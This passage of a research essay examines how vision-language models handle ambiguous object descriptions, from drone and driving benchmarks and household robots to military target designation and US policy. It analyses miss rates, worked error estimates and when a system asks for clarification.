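| RDAgent | 23.5% | 58.1% | 22% |

When no object matched the description, CogVLM and Qwen-VL still drew a box essentially every time, and training Qwen-VL on RefDrone didn't change this. Grounding DINO without RefDrone training usually drew no box in these cases, but it also missed nearly all the objects that did match a description.

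RDAgent, which combines GPT-4o with a detector trained on VisDrone, found by far the most objects. GPT-4o also wrote the descriptions, which may have helped RDAgent. But RDAgent drew a box for about four in five of the descriptions that matched nothing.

Models miss many objects because they are small. After training, Qwen-VL's accuracy was 30.2% on large objects, 10.6% on medium ones and 0.7% on those smaller than 32 × 32 pixels. Shikra, ONE-PEACE and SPHINX-v2 can output only one box, so they can't fully answer any expression that describes several objects.

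These models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models still make many errors on drone images. In *Drone-PUR* (2026), the best of 22 general-purpose models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered 66.1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

### UniRef-UAV and absent targets

UniRef-UAV, from July 2026, tests more recent models and reports absent targets separately. Its 156,987 queries contain text alone or text with a reference picture. Of these queries, 70.6% match one object, 22.1% match several, and 7.3% match none. For the last group, annotators chose objects that could plausibly appear in the scene but did not.

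The table shows results for text-only queries. A set is exact if the model marks every matching object and nothing else. Tian and colleagues don't report this score separately for queries with one match and queries with several.

| Model | Exact set | Box returned when nothing matches |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 38B | 14.8% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 20.5% | 97.0% |
| GLM-4.6V | 18.6% | 87.8% |
| LocateAnything 3B | 16.5% | 56.3% |
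| Gemma 4 31B | 20.4% | 16.0% |
| MM-Grounding-DINO | 12.7% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, trained on UniRef-UAV | 32.0% | 50.8% |
| UAV-URNet, trained on UniRef-UAV | 52.8% | 3.6% |

Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 found the exact set of matching objects about equally often, but Qwen3.6 was six times as likely to return a box when nothing matched. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Both allowed an empty list, but Qwen3.6 was told to "locate" the described object, while Gemma 4 was asked for the boxes of "all objects matching" the description. The scoring software also counted unreadable answers as empty, so a model with garbled output would seem good at recognizing when nothing matched.

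A reference picture can supply a detail that the user left out. For example, a user who wants the grey van could send a picture of it along with "the vehicle by the wall". UAV-URNet found the exact set of objects for 65.3% of queries when the picture showed the same object a few seconds earlier, which is close to pointing at it, and for 47.2% when the picture showed a similar object from the web. Pictures also helped when the target was absent. A version of the model without them correctly returned nothing for 51.0% of those queries, compared with 93.5% for a version with them.

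If the two vans look the same, a picture of one fits both. For this reason, Tian and colleagues removed queries with several matches from the picture-only part of the test. The prompts in that part told the model to find the object most similar to the picture, or to return nothing if there was no similar object of the same category. GLM-4.6V returned a box every time the target was absent.

A false match can end a drone's search. *A Simple Yet Effective Agent for Open-World Aerial Object Search* (2026) describes a simulated drone looking for a red fire hydrant. The drone approached a red object on the grass beside a road and confirmed it as the target because the color and setting matched and it had not checked the object's shape.

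### Finding every match and noticing ambiguity

In RefDrone and UniRef-UAV, the correct answer is every object that fits the description. If two vans were by a wall and an annotator had marked only the grey one as "the vehicle by the wall", the reviewers would have had to reword the description or mark both vans. These benchmarks, like gRefCOCO, therefore leave out cases where the user means one vehicle but the description fits two. CandVG includes such cases, but it uses everyday photographs instead of drone images.

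A model that scores well on expressions describing several objects could probably mark both vans if the user said "the vehicles by the wall". It might still mark only one van when the user says "the vehicle", since models rely heavily on wording in other tests. Sun and colleagues designed NGDINO to predict how many objects an expression describes, and it chose correctly among 0, 1, 2, 3 and "4 or more" for 53.5% of expressions. This doesn't show whether it would count both vans when the user says "the vehicle", because a plural noun already indicates more than one object.

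Results on absent targets measure a different mistake from choosing between several matching objects without asking. Qwen3.6's 97.0% suggests that it would often mark something even if there were no vehicle by the wall. UAV-URNet's 3.6% shows that it can withhold a box when nothing fits the description, but that ability doesn't help when two vans both fit.

A model can correctly return boxes around both vans without the user learning that the description was ambiguous. If the flight software then goes to the first box on the list, the drone has chosen a van without asking. To avoid this, the software would have to detect that a singular phrase produced two boxes, then show them to the user or ask which one was meant. *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes drone navigation systems in research that clarify incomplete or ambiguous instructions through dialogue, starting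 with one called AVDN.

### Passenger commands in Talk2Car

*Talk2Car* (2019) collected passenger commands for self-driving cars in street scenes from Boston and Singapore, and marked the one object each command refers to. On average, an image contains more than four objects of the same type as the marked one, but the command often includes a detail that identifies it, such as "the biker with the red jacket".

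Deruyttere, Milewski and Moens (2021), in *Giving Commands to a Self-Driving Car*, added a way for the car to ask. Their best version works as follows:

1. Five grounding models, trained from different random starting points, each receive the image and the command.
2. A separate model predicts the type of object that the command refers to, and the system ignores objects of other types.
3. Each grounding model votes for one object.
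4. If all five agree, the car acts. If they don't, it highlights every object that received a vote on a touchscreen, and can also ask "Do you mean … or …?"

On the 1,163 validation commands, the published figures imply that the five models agreed about 59% of the time. They were right in 84.3% of those cases, so the car would have chosen the wrong object without asking for about 9% of all commands. It would have asked about the other 41%, offering 2.4 objects on average. These included the intended object 70.0% of the time. If the passenger always chose it when offered, the car would identify the right object for 78.4% of all commands.

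Under that assumption, asking raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points overall. The 12.6% gain reported in the paper's abstract matches the result for the "ambiguous" subset, which contains images with several objects of the target's type, whether or not the command singles one out. Nobody labeled which commands fit more than one object, so the detection rate and the number of unnecessary questions are unknown.

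Disagreement among the models is also an imperfect sign of ambiguity. If all five pick the nearer of two vans by the wall, the car will drive to it without asking. But they may disagree about a clear command because the scene is dark or the object is far away. In one example, the system was told to get behind "the white car" and was unsure whether that meant a white car or a yellow one.

A question can also fail by describing every candidate in the same words, as the researchers' question generators did in 37% to 42% of the images in a test with human judges. A passenger can't answer "Do you mean the first truck on the right or the first truck on the right?" The touchscreen avoids this problem because it shows the objects themselves.

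Later work on driving commands has mostly tried to improve the single best guess. *Think Before You Drive* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) included a test set labeled "ambiguous". On this set, UNINEXT found the annotated object 71.3% of the time, MiniGPT-v2 55.4% and LLaVA-NeXT 37.8%. As with RefCOCO, models get no credit for asking. A miss can also be a badly placed box around the right vehicle, so UNINEXT chose the wrong one at most 28.7% of the time.

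## What the studies measure and how often a wrong object follows

A robot that overlooks an ambiguity can still pick the right object by luck, so a miss rate overstates how often it acts on the wrong one. Miss rates also measure different things across studies. The table lists some of them, along with how often each model flagged clear cases as ambiguous.

| Study and model | What it received | Asked about ambiguity or left to act | Could it ask the user? | Ambiguous cases missed | Clear cases flagged |
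|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testoni and colleagues, GPT-4o | Photograph, question | Left to answer | Yes | 56.7% | Not reported |
| Dai and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini | Photograph, question | Left to answer | Yes | 98.5% | Not reported |
| Riedler and colleagues, Qwen3-VL | Photograph, question | Left to answer | Yes | Nearly 100% | Not reported |
| Riedler and colleagues, Qwen3-VL | Photograph, question | Told to ask if the referent was unclear | Yes | 56% | About 18% |
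| *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | Photograph, instruction | Left to plan | Yes | 83.5% (eight kinds of faulty instruction) | None in the benchmark |
| Ivanova and colleagues, KnowNo with GPT-4 | Text list of objects | Left to score options | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Rana and colleagues, SG-CoT | Scene graph | Told to check | Yes | 23% | Unclear |
| Chisari and colleagues, AmbResVLM | Photograph, instruction | Trained to judge | Yes | 22% | 85% |
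| Cecchinato and colleagues, Qwen3-VL, duplicates | Photograph, instruction | Asked | No | 67.2% | 5.6% |
| Ding and colleagues, Qwen3-VL, duplicates | Frames from a room scan, instruction | Asked | No | 72.5% | 21.8% |
| Inadumi and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra | Photograph, dialogue | Told to mark every candidate | No | 40.1% of candidate objects | 8.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, π0.5 | Camera images, instruction | Left to act | No | Not tested | Not tested |

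The household search and drone studies don't appear because they count completed tasks or correctly marked objects and give no miss rate. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*, for example, reports that its trained agent succeeded on 56.9% of interactive tasks in simulation. The agent can ask the user questions, but a failure could come from a missed ambiguity, a poor search or a badly chosen action.

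### Why an average would mislead

"Missed" has several meanings in the table. GPT-4o's 56.7% includes replies such as "The bus in the middle is blue", which give the user a chance to object. Qwen3-VL's 67.2% is the share of duplicate-object instructions it labeled "non-ambiguous". GPT-5.6 Terra's 40.1% is a percentage of candidate objects rather than instructions.

The prompt can matter more than the model. In the tests by Cecchinato and colleagues, Qwen3-VL missed between 43.1% and 93.1% of the duplicate-object cases, depending on the prompt's language and whether it included examples. The table's two rates for Qwen3-VL on duplicates, 67.2% and 72.5%, are close, but this may be a coincidence because the rate varies so much with the prompt.

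Tests also contain different mixes of ambiguity. With the same prompt that produced the 67.2%, Qwen3-VL missed only 28.4% of all the ambiguous instructions in JAG-D, because about half of them used a pronoun or omitted the object, and it nearly always caught those. The balance of clear and ambiguous items affects accuracy, though it doesn't directly change a miss rate. A model that called everything clear would be right on 51.7% of JAG-D and 47.5% of Ambi3D. Ambi3D also excludes instructions its annotators disagreed on, which a robot would still have to handle.

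The models also span several years. The planners in the AmbiK kitchen tests date from 2023 and 2024, while GPT-5.6 is from 2026. The table can't show whether newer models are better, because no test included more than one of these generations.

### Being asked and being left to act

Half the rows describe models that were told to look for ambiguity, which may do better than models simply told to act. Riedler and colleagues offer the cleanest comparison, because they tested the same model on the same questions with and without that instruction. With it, Qwen3-VL asked for clarification on 44% of the ambiguous questions, up from almost zero. Judging by its overall score, it also asked on roughly 18% of the clear ones.

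*The Yes-Man Syndrome* found a larger effect in robot planning. It tested models on 6,069 instructions, based on photographs from five robotics datasets, where the robot should hold back. Some instructions describe an object in a way that fits several things in the scene, and others name a missing object or request something impossible. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a Google model for planning robot actions, held back on 16.5% of them. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39.0%. The best prompting strategy raised the Gemini Robotics model's rate to 93.6%.

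A model that refused every instruction would score 100% on that benchmark, so the 93.6% may come with many needless refusals. That figure also covers eight kinds of faulty instruction, and the rate for ambiguous objects alone could be higher or lower.

A model may detect ambiguity poorly even when asked about it, as Qwen3-VL's worst miss rate on the JAG-D duplicates shows. Tests that include this question probably still overestimate how well a robot would detect ambiguity when told only "pass me the mug".

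### From a missed ambiguity to a wrong object

If *n* objects fit an instruction and the speaker wants a specific one, a robot that picks among them at random will be wrong with probability 1 − 1/*n*. That is 50% for two objects, 67% for three, 75% for four and 90% for ten.

The candidate sets in CandVG, the benchmark by Inadumi and colleagues, contain between 2 and 15 objects. If RynnBrain 8B drew one box each time, its recall divided by its precision (0.243 / 0.753 = 0.32) gives a rough estimate of the average of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of candidates in a set. A robot choosing at random from those sets would therefore pick the wrong object about two thirds of the time. The researchers deliberately balanced the set sizes when choosing dialogues, so ordinary requests may involve fewer candidates.

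To combine this with the detection rate, let *p* be the share of instructions that are ambiguous, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. If the robot asks whenever it detects ambiguity and every question leads it to the right object, then

share ending on a wrong object = *p* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − 1/*n*)

share drawing a needless question = (1 − *p*) × *f*

The formula assumes that the speaker cares which object the robot picks. If either mug would do, neither choice is wrong, and asking would only bother the speaker.

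When Qwen3-VL had to choose one object for each of the 58 JAG-D instructions with duplicates, it failed on 26 (45%). With two mugs per scene, random choice would fail 50% of the time. But Qwen3-VL also failed to box the right object for 12.5% of clear instructions, and including errors of that kind would raise the expected failure rate for random choice to about 56%. The model may have done slightly better than chance, but 58 instructions are too few to be sure.

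### A worked example with 100 instructions

Suppose a household robot uses Qwen3-VL to check each of 100 instructions, of which 20 fit two identical-looking objects, such as two white mugs, and 80 are clear. The 20% share is an assumption, since none of the studies measured how often people give robots ambiguous instructions.

At the JAG-D rates, the model detects 32.8% of the ambiguous instructions and misses 67.2%, or 13.4 of the 20. The robot picks the wrong object in half of those, about 6.7. The model also wrongly flags 5.6% of the 80 clear instructions, causing about 4.5 needless questions. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

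| Ambiguous instructions out of 100 | Missed | Wrong object | Useful questions | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 13.4 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 33.6 | 16.8 | 16.4 | 2.8 |

The same model makes ten times as many wrong choices when 50% of descriptions are ambiguous as when 5% are. The share of its questions that are needless falls from about three quarters at 5% to about one in seven at 50%. At 5%, a user might reasonably start ignoring the questions.

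The prompt also changes the result. At the 20% share, the Japanese prompt without examples would reduce wrong choices from 6.7 to 4.3 but raise needless questions from 4.5 to 13.5, adding nearly four needless questions for each wrong choice avoided. The English prompt without examples would give 2.6 needless questions and 9.3 wrong choices, only slightly fewer than the 10 a robot would make if it never asked.

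Even with one fixed prompt, the small sample leaves the detection rate somewhat uncertain. Its 95% interval is about 22% to 46%, which corresponds to between 5.4 and 7.8 wrong choices.

These totals leave out failures on clear instructions and failures after a useful question. At the 12.5% failure rate, the 75.5 clear instructions the robot acts on without asking would add about 9.4 failures, more than the ambiguity causes. Some of these may be badly placed boxes around the right object. Jang and Kim gave their two trained models a clarifying hint on 100 highly ambiguous questions, and the models then answered 80 and 73 correctly. At those rates, between one and two of the 6.6 useful questions would still end in an error.

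### How common ambiguity is in practice

Benchmarks can't show how often instructions are ambiguous in ordinary use, because their designers choose how many ambiguous items to include. Ambi3D's figure of at least 28%, for instructions that weren't written to be ambiguous, doesn't show this either.

*NarrativeFlow* (2026), which presents a vision-language-action model, sorts 100 failures by cause and attributes 9 to ambiguous instructions. This share of failures is only limited evidence of how often an ambiguous instruction leads to a wrong object. In one case, two towers of blocks were in view and the instruction was to "move the block from one tower to the other", which doesn't identify the block. Another 30 failures came from misunderstanding the instruction or the scene.

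The 9% is a share of failures, so it can't replace the 20% in the example. It leaves out the ambiguous instructions on which the model guessed correctly. With two equally likely candidates, the model would guess correctly about as often as it guessed wrong. The 9% also depends on how often the model fails for other reasons. If a better model stopped misunderstanding clear instructions, ambiguity would cause a larger share of the remaining failures, even if people gave the same instructions.

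### When the robot prefers the prominent object

In RACQUET, when models described only one object, they picked the largest or most central candidate about three quarters of the time, so their choices were not random. This habit leads to the right object only when the speaker meant that candidate.

Take two vans, one of which looks more prominent in the robot's camera. Let *a* be the probability that the robot picks the prominent van and *s* the probability that the speaker means it. If the two choices are otherwise independent, the chance of error is

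*a* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*) × *s*

Suppose *a* is 0.8. The table applies this to the 13.4 missed ambiguities in the worked example.

| How often speakers mean the prominent object | Chance of error | Wrong objects out of 13.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 6.7 |
| 20% | 68% | 9.1 |

If speakers mean each van equally often, a preference for the more prominent van doesn't change the overall error rate, but most of the errors affect people who wanted the less prominent one. A person who always wants the less prominent van will get the wrong one 80% of the time.

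Speakers may mean the prominent object more often than not, because someone who wants the van at the back has more reason to say "the one at the back", while someone who wants the obvious one may not think to add anything. But an object can be prominent to the robot and not to the speaker. Jang and Kim, for instance, score prominence from a photograph, with a weight of 0.7 on an object's size in the picture and 0.3 on its position relative to the center. Those scores would change if the robot drove around the vans, even though the speaker still wanted the same one.

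### Is silent guessing often reasonable?

People leave out details because they expect listeners to fill them in, and a robot that asked about every mug would be exhausting to use. Testoni and colleagues give the example of two friends, Anne and Bob, at an intersection with several buses, where Bob asks where "the bus" is headed. Anne could ask which bus he means, but if she knows him well, she might infer that he means the vintage one. On this view, many of the "missed" ambiguities in the table are sensible guesses that benchmarks count as mistakes.

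Models are sometimes right to choose without asking. In Jang and Kim's study, annotators nearly always preferred a direct answer when one object dominated the picture. Untrained models scored very low on these cases, but that seems to be because the scoring makes a fine distinction between answering directly and inferring from context which object is meant. The low scores therefore aren't good evidence that the models' answers were wrong.

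The models also answered directly when nothing in the scene favored one object, whereas the RACQUET volunteers usually pointed out the ambiguity. A listener who always guesses will often be right when the scene does favor one object, but a correct guess doesn't show that the listener considered the context.

JAG-D tests the defence more directly, because 174 of its ambiguous instructions come with a dialogue that settles which object the speaker means. Qwen3-VL picked the right object in 39% of these cases without the dialogue and 73% with it, so it still failed in about 27% of cases when it had enough context. It failed in about 12% of cases when the instruction was clear and came with a dialogue, so ordinary grounding errors probably explain less than half of its failures on the ambiguous instructions with a dialogue.

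The published figures imply that dialogue raised accuracy from about 34% to 59% on the 58 ambiguous instructions where it was designed not to resolve the ambiguity. Cecchinato and colleagues suggest that such dialogues may still mention helpful locations or attributes. A robot with this model would still be wrong about four times in ten on such instructions, and the test gave the model no way to say that it was unsure.

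Models can learn when a guess is reasonable, though with some trade-off. After Jang and Kim trained a small model on examples, it inferred the referent as intended in 92.2% of cases with one dominant object and listed the options in 61.3% of cases with two or three. Further training with rewards raised the rate of listing options to 82.2% but lowered the rate of inferring the referent to 77.0%. Prominence could also mislead the trained model. When asked "What color is this?" about a picture of sky, rocks, grass and a horse, it gave the horse's color instead of the expected clarifying question.

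How accurate a guess has to be depends on how much worse a mistake is than a question. If fetching the wrong mug is as annoying as five questions, and one question would settle the matter, guessing makes sense only when the chance of error is below one in five. A robot that doesn't know which of two mugs the user wants has a one in two chance of error, so it makes sense to ask. If it knows that the user picks the blue one nine times out of ten, the chance of error drops to one in ten and guessing makes sense.

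Even then, the argument supports guessing more than it supports staying silent about the guess. The robot could say "I'll bring the blue mug" as it sets off, which takes the user no effort if the guess is right and lets them stop the robot if it's wrong. But to choose a useful detail, the robot has to know that there is another mug and that it isn't blue.

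## What the rates mean for designating military targets

*Target designation* means telling a weapon, sensor or crew which object is the target. If an operator designated a target as "the vehicle by the wall" and there were two vans there, a system that chose one without asking could attack the wrong one. The laboratory results make that error plausible, but they can't show how often it would happen, because they come from household robots, photographs and simulations, and military drone software may not choose targets from descriptions.

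### Plain-language orders to groups of drones

The best-documented program is the US Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a contest with up to $100 million in prizes to build software that lets people direct fleets of unmanned vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, launched it on January 13, 2026, with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

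In the launch announcement, DIU (2026) calls for software that can turn a commander's intent "from voice, text, and haptic input" into machine actions. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the warfare group, adds that the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. The announcement doesn't specify a confirmation step to ensure this, and it doesn't mention choosing targets from descriptions.

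Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes two sample orders from the guidance for companies. One, "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", identifies the craft by number, so it is clear which ones are meant. The other tells the vehicles to hold position and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The software would have to recognize a threat, but any threat would count. Neither order requires the software to pick out one particular object from a description, as "attack the vehicle by the wall" would.

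The guidance also says the software has to work when communications come and go, and has to show operators a realistic picture of the link and of what the vehicles are doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control". An operator who meant the grey van and doesn't know that the drone chose the white one has such a false assumption, although the passage seems to be more about communications and autonomy than wording. According to Breaking Defense, the software should also adapt its plan to new information without stopping to ask for new instructions, which favors choosing without asking.

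Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports the department's November 19 announcement that it had advanced the program. The evaluation looks at how well operators can "task, manage and understand" the vehicles, and the department will publish the results when the challenge ends. The announcement doesn't describe a confirmation step either.

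A separate Pentagon experiment, Swarm Forge, did involve attacks. On January 8, 2026, one leader drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator of the official video said the leader drone would "identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Neither account includes whether the operator used words, coordinates or a mark on a screen.

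Some companies are building on the same kind of model that controls the robot arms. Flaherty's *Swarm control* describes a demonstration by Scout AI in which a vision-language-action model turned a high-level objective into coordinated actions by a ground vehicle and several drones. Standard models of this type can't output a question, so any ability to ask would have to come from another part of the system.

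### Ambiguous orders in the Army's SCOUT recordings

US Army researchers have recorded how people give orders to a robot that can ask questions. *Bot Language* (Marge, Bonial and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the five-year project, which aimed to let soldiers and robots talk to each other, partly so that a robot could ask about an unclear order. The recordings, which make up the Situated Corpus of Understanding Transactions (SCOUT), involve no weapons. Participants sent a small wheeled robot through a house-like building to count things such as doorways, shovels and shoes.

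*SCOUT* (Lukin, Bonial and colleagues, 2024) describes 278 dialogues with 93 participants, called Commanders. Each Commander spoke to the robot and saw its text replies, a map and still photographs taken on request. In the first three of the four experiments, a hidden experimenter with a live video feed answered as the robot, while a second experimenter drove it. Dialogues from those three experiments therefore show how a trained person handles ambiguous orders.

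In one dialogue, the Commander said "robot proceed through the doorway". The experimenter replied, "I see more than one doorway. The one to my left?" and the Commander confirmed. The question appeared about 25 seconds after the order, the Commander answered in about 2 seconds, and the driver received the order another 23 seconds later. Most of the delay came from the experimenter's own work, and the Commander had given two more instructions in the meantime, so the question itself added very little time.

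*Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* (Bonial, Lukin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example closer to the two vans. The order "face the doorway on your right in front of you" included two details but didn't settle which doorway the Commander meant. The experimenter began to describe two doorways but sent the message unfinished. The Commander understood anyway and replied, "the one closest to you".

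A third Commander told the robot to continue down a hallway "underneath the overhead light". The light was in the photograph the Commander was looking at, but the robot had since moved and the light was no longer in view. After 46 seconds, the experimenter replied that there was no overhead light in sight and offered a new photograph. The Commander then gave a new order with a red bucket as the landmark.

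The experimenters followed written rules on when to ask for clarification. In the pilot work, described in *Applying the Wizard-of-Oz Technique to Multimodal Human-Robot Dialogue* (Marge, Bonial and colleagues, 2017), the experimenter had to check for unclear wording and for mismatches between the order and the surroundings. The rules in *Balancing Efficiency and Coverage in Human-Robot Dialogue Collection* (Marge, Bonial and colleagues, 2018) required every order to have a clear action and a clear endpoint. If an order could not be carried out, the experimenter always asked for clarification. In the first two experiments, the robot successfully carried out an order in 83% and 87% of exchanges. These aren't rates of clear orders, because an exchange could succeed after a question or fail for some other reason.

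Lukin and colleagues don't report how many orders could refer to more than one object. However, annotators labeled how all 89,056 utterances relate to one another, including which ones ask for clarification. Researchers could use these labels to estimate how often people give ambiguous orders, instead of assuming a rate as in the previous section's error calculation. They would first have to separate questions about which object is meant, such as "which doorway?", from other questions, such as "how far?".

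In the fourth experiment, software took over the conversation. In tests on earlier dialogues, it chose the correct response 61% to 75% of the time, depending on how the researchers trained it. More than half of its wrong responses would still have moved the conversation forward. Speech recognition had a word error rate of 25% and, for example, turned "turn right 45 degrees" into "turn right for you to grieve".

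The project also produced three dialogue prototypes. The last, JUDI, became an Army interface for talking to robots. Bonial and colleagues write that these systems lack grounding, the component that links words to objects. Such software can respond to "keep moving forward" by asking where to stop, because the order has no endpoint, but it can't detect that "the doorway" fits two doorways. The vision-language models in the JAG-D test had a similar weakness with duplicate mugs. In SCOUT, a person rather than software noticed the second doorway.

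### How aircrews check that they have the right target

Pilots and ground troops faced this problem long before language models. In close air support, aircraft attack targets near friendly forces, and a controller who is usually on the ground directs them. The controller may see a van from street level while the pilot sees its roof from several kilometers away. US Joint Publication 3-09.3, the military's manual on close air support, deals with the difference through a sequence of checks:

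1. The controller reads out a standard briefing. It includes the target's elevation, description and location, any mark such as smoke or a laser, and the position of friendly forces.
2. The aircrew read back critical items, including the elevation, the location and any restrictions on the attack.
3. The controller and the aircrew *correlate* the target, which means making sure that they are both looking at the same object. The controller may start with a large feature that both can see and work towards the target in small steps, while the aircrew describe what they see.
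4. The controller clears the aircraft to attack.

Steps 2 and 3 catch different errors. Suppose the controller says "the vehicle by the wall" and the pilot repeats it. The readback confirms that the pilot heard the words, but not which van the pilot is looking at. If the pilot instead says "I see two vans by the wall, and I'm looking at the white one", the controller learns from the added detail that there are two vans and that the pilot has the wrong one.

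A robot that answers "driving to the vehicle by the wall" has only read back the instruction. To do the equivalent of step 3, it would have to describe its chosen van in new words, based on the image. Models can get such details wrong, as some did in Riedler and colleagues' steering tests. A wrong detail might cause a needless correction or happen to match the van the operator wanted.

Under the manual, the crew of an aircraft attacking a set of coordinates reads them back from the aircraft's system or the weapon, not from their notes, so that the controller can check the numbers the weapon will use. For a system that takes descriptions, the equivalent would be to show the object the guidance software has selected. A written confirmation from a separate language model could describe the grey van while the guidance software tracks the white one.

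These checks don't always involve a new approval for each weapon. Under one form of control, the controller can clear an aircraft for several attacks within set restrictions. The description and restrictions then have to be clear enough to cover targets the controller may not discuss one by one.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every target. The appropriate level can depend on the weapon and how commanders use it.

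The directive also requires realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, place and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator.

That last requirement resembles a rule to ask when in doubt, but a system can follow it only if it detects the ambiguity. If the software finds one van and misses the other, the scene appears to match the operator's intention and nothing prompts it to stop. To find this failure, testers would have to include scenes with two vehicles that match the description. Realistic weather, terrain and countermeasures would not reveal it if each description matched only one vehicle.

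Ambiguous descriptions also complicate one of the directive's main distinctions. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, while an *autonomous* weapon can select and engage targets without further human input. If an operator says "the vehicle by the wall" and the software picks one of two vans, the software has chosen the individual target, even if the designers intended the weapon to be semi-autonomous.

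Under the original 2012 version, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle lost contact, it was not to select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. If two vans match the description, the operator has "already selected" one only if someone resolved the ambiguity before the link failed.

### Differences from the laboratory

Similar vehicles are common in military settings. A convoy may consist of trucks of the same model and color, and drone images may not show the small details that distinguish them. If one of six matching trucks is the target and the system picks at random, it will be wrong five times out of six. CandVG includes sets this large, but the duplicate mugs in JAG-D and the doorways in SCOUT usually involve only a few candidates.

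An opponent can also add matching objects on purpose. If three decoys and one real launcher all fit the description, a random choice is wrong 75% of the time. Benchmarks have no equivalent, because their objects aren't placed to mislead the robot. Decoys also weaken the main remedy, asking the operator, because the answer helps only if the operator can tell the launcher from the decoys.

An observer on the ground and a drone overhead have more different views of a scene than a person and a robot at a kitchen table. If one van hides another from the observer, a description of a van by a wall may seem clear to the observer but match two vans in the drone's view. If a roof hides one of the vans from the drone, it finds only one match, which may be the wrong van, and nothing prompts it to ask. A delay between seeing and speaking adds to the problem, as the SCOUT Commander with the old photograph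 found. Vehicles are also more likely than hallway lights to have moved during that delay.

Speech recognition errors can make a clear order ambiguous. If two vans are by the wall and only one is grey, "the grey van by the wall" is clear, but it becomes ambiguous if the recognizer drops "grey". At SCOUT's word error rate of 25%, an important word could often be lost, although newer speech recognition may do much better. Breaking Defense points out that troops would want voice control because their hands and eyes are busy, which is also when noise and stress are likely to be worst.

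When a communications link fails, the system can't ask for clarification, so it has to wait, give up or act on the information it already has. None of the tests in the earlier sections measured what a model does when it has a question but can't reach the user.

Using coordinates also reduces the risk, because they don't depend on how many vans fit a phrase. But a position accurate to 10 meters can't separate two vans parked 3 meters apart, and coordinates go out of date when a vehicle drives away. If someone measures the position of the wrong van, the weapon will still go to that van.

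Shared live video lets an operator mark an object directly instead of describing it. SCOUT's Commanders had only still photographs, so they depended more on words. Video also lets the operator see what the drone is approaching, if the link holds and the picture is wide enough to include the alternatives.

Trained operators can learn to include distinguishing details and to expect a description back, but they don't automatically learn this from experience with a robot. Lukin and colleagues cite earlier work in which Commanders gave more orders based on landmarks ("move to the door in front of you") over time and with growing trust, and fewer based on distance ("move forward five feet"). Landmark orders are quicker and more natural, but the same order can fit two doors. When software took over the conversation, Commanders used 320 different words, compared with 661 to 738 in sets of the same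 number of dialogues. Simpler wording may help speech recognition but leave out the adjective that identifies the object.

Because some of these differences would raise the miss rate and others would lower it, a household miss rate can't serve as a lower or upper limit on a weapon's. The formula for wrong choices also needs four new inputs: how often operators give ambiguous descriptions, how often that particular system notices the ambiguity, how many objects fit the description, and how many errors a person catches before the attack.

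### When to ask

A system should ask when the expected cost of a mistake is greater than the cost of the delay. If *e* is the chance of choosing the wrong object, *C* is the cost of that mistake and *D* is the cost of waiting for an answer, the rule is

ask when *e* × *C* > *D*

This is the same rule as in the mug-fetching example, but with higher stakes. *Decision-Theoretic Question Generation for Situated Reference Resolution* (2021) also applies decision theory to a robot's questions about which object a speaker means. All numbers in the table below are invented, and the costs are in arbitrary units.

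| Situation | Chance of error | Cost of a mistake | Expected cost of acting | Cost of delay | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph one of two vans | 50% | 4 | 2 | 5 | Act |
| Attack one of two vans, no urgency | 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 5 | Ask |
| Attack one of two vans, troops in danger | 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | Ask |
| Attack a van the operator has marked, troops in danger | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 300 | Act |

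In the second row, the system should ask unless the chance of error is below 5 / 1,000, or 0.5%. In the third row, urgency raises that limit to 30%, but choosing between two equally likely vans carries a 50% chance of error, which is still too high. The last row shows why it helps to settle the target before the situation becomes urgent.

The simple rule assumes that the answer removes all doubt. If a chance of error *r* remains after the answer, a question is worth asking when (*e* − *r*) × *C* > *D*. With one launcher and three perfect decoys, *e* is 75%. If the operator can't tell them apart either, *r* is also 75%, so asking doesn't reduce the chance of error. The system should then look from another angle, wait or abandon the attack.

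The rule only compares acting with asking, and a low expected loss doesn't make an attack lawful. The law of armed conflict separately requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify their targets. Any number assigned to a bystander's death is also far more open to dispute than one assigned to a wasted trip to the kitchen.

A more practical difficulty is that the rule needs an accurate estimate of *e*, the chance of error. A system that has failed to detect the grey van may estimate *e* at 0.1% when it is really 50%. If a mistake counts as 1,000 units of harm and a delay as 5, the expected harm of attacking appears to be 1, so the system attacks without asking. If the system relies on its own confidence, the rule therefore fails in the cases where it matters most.

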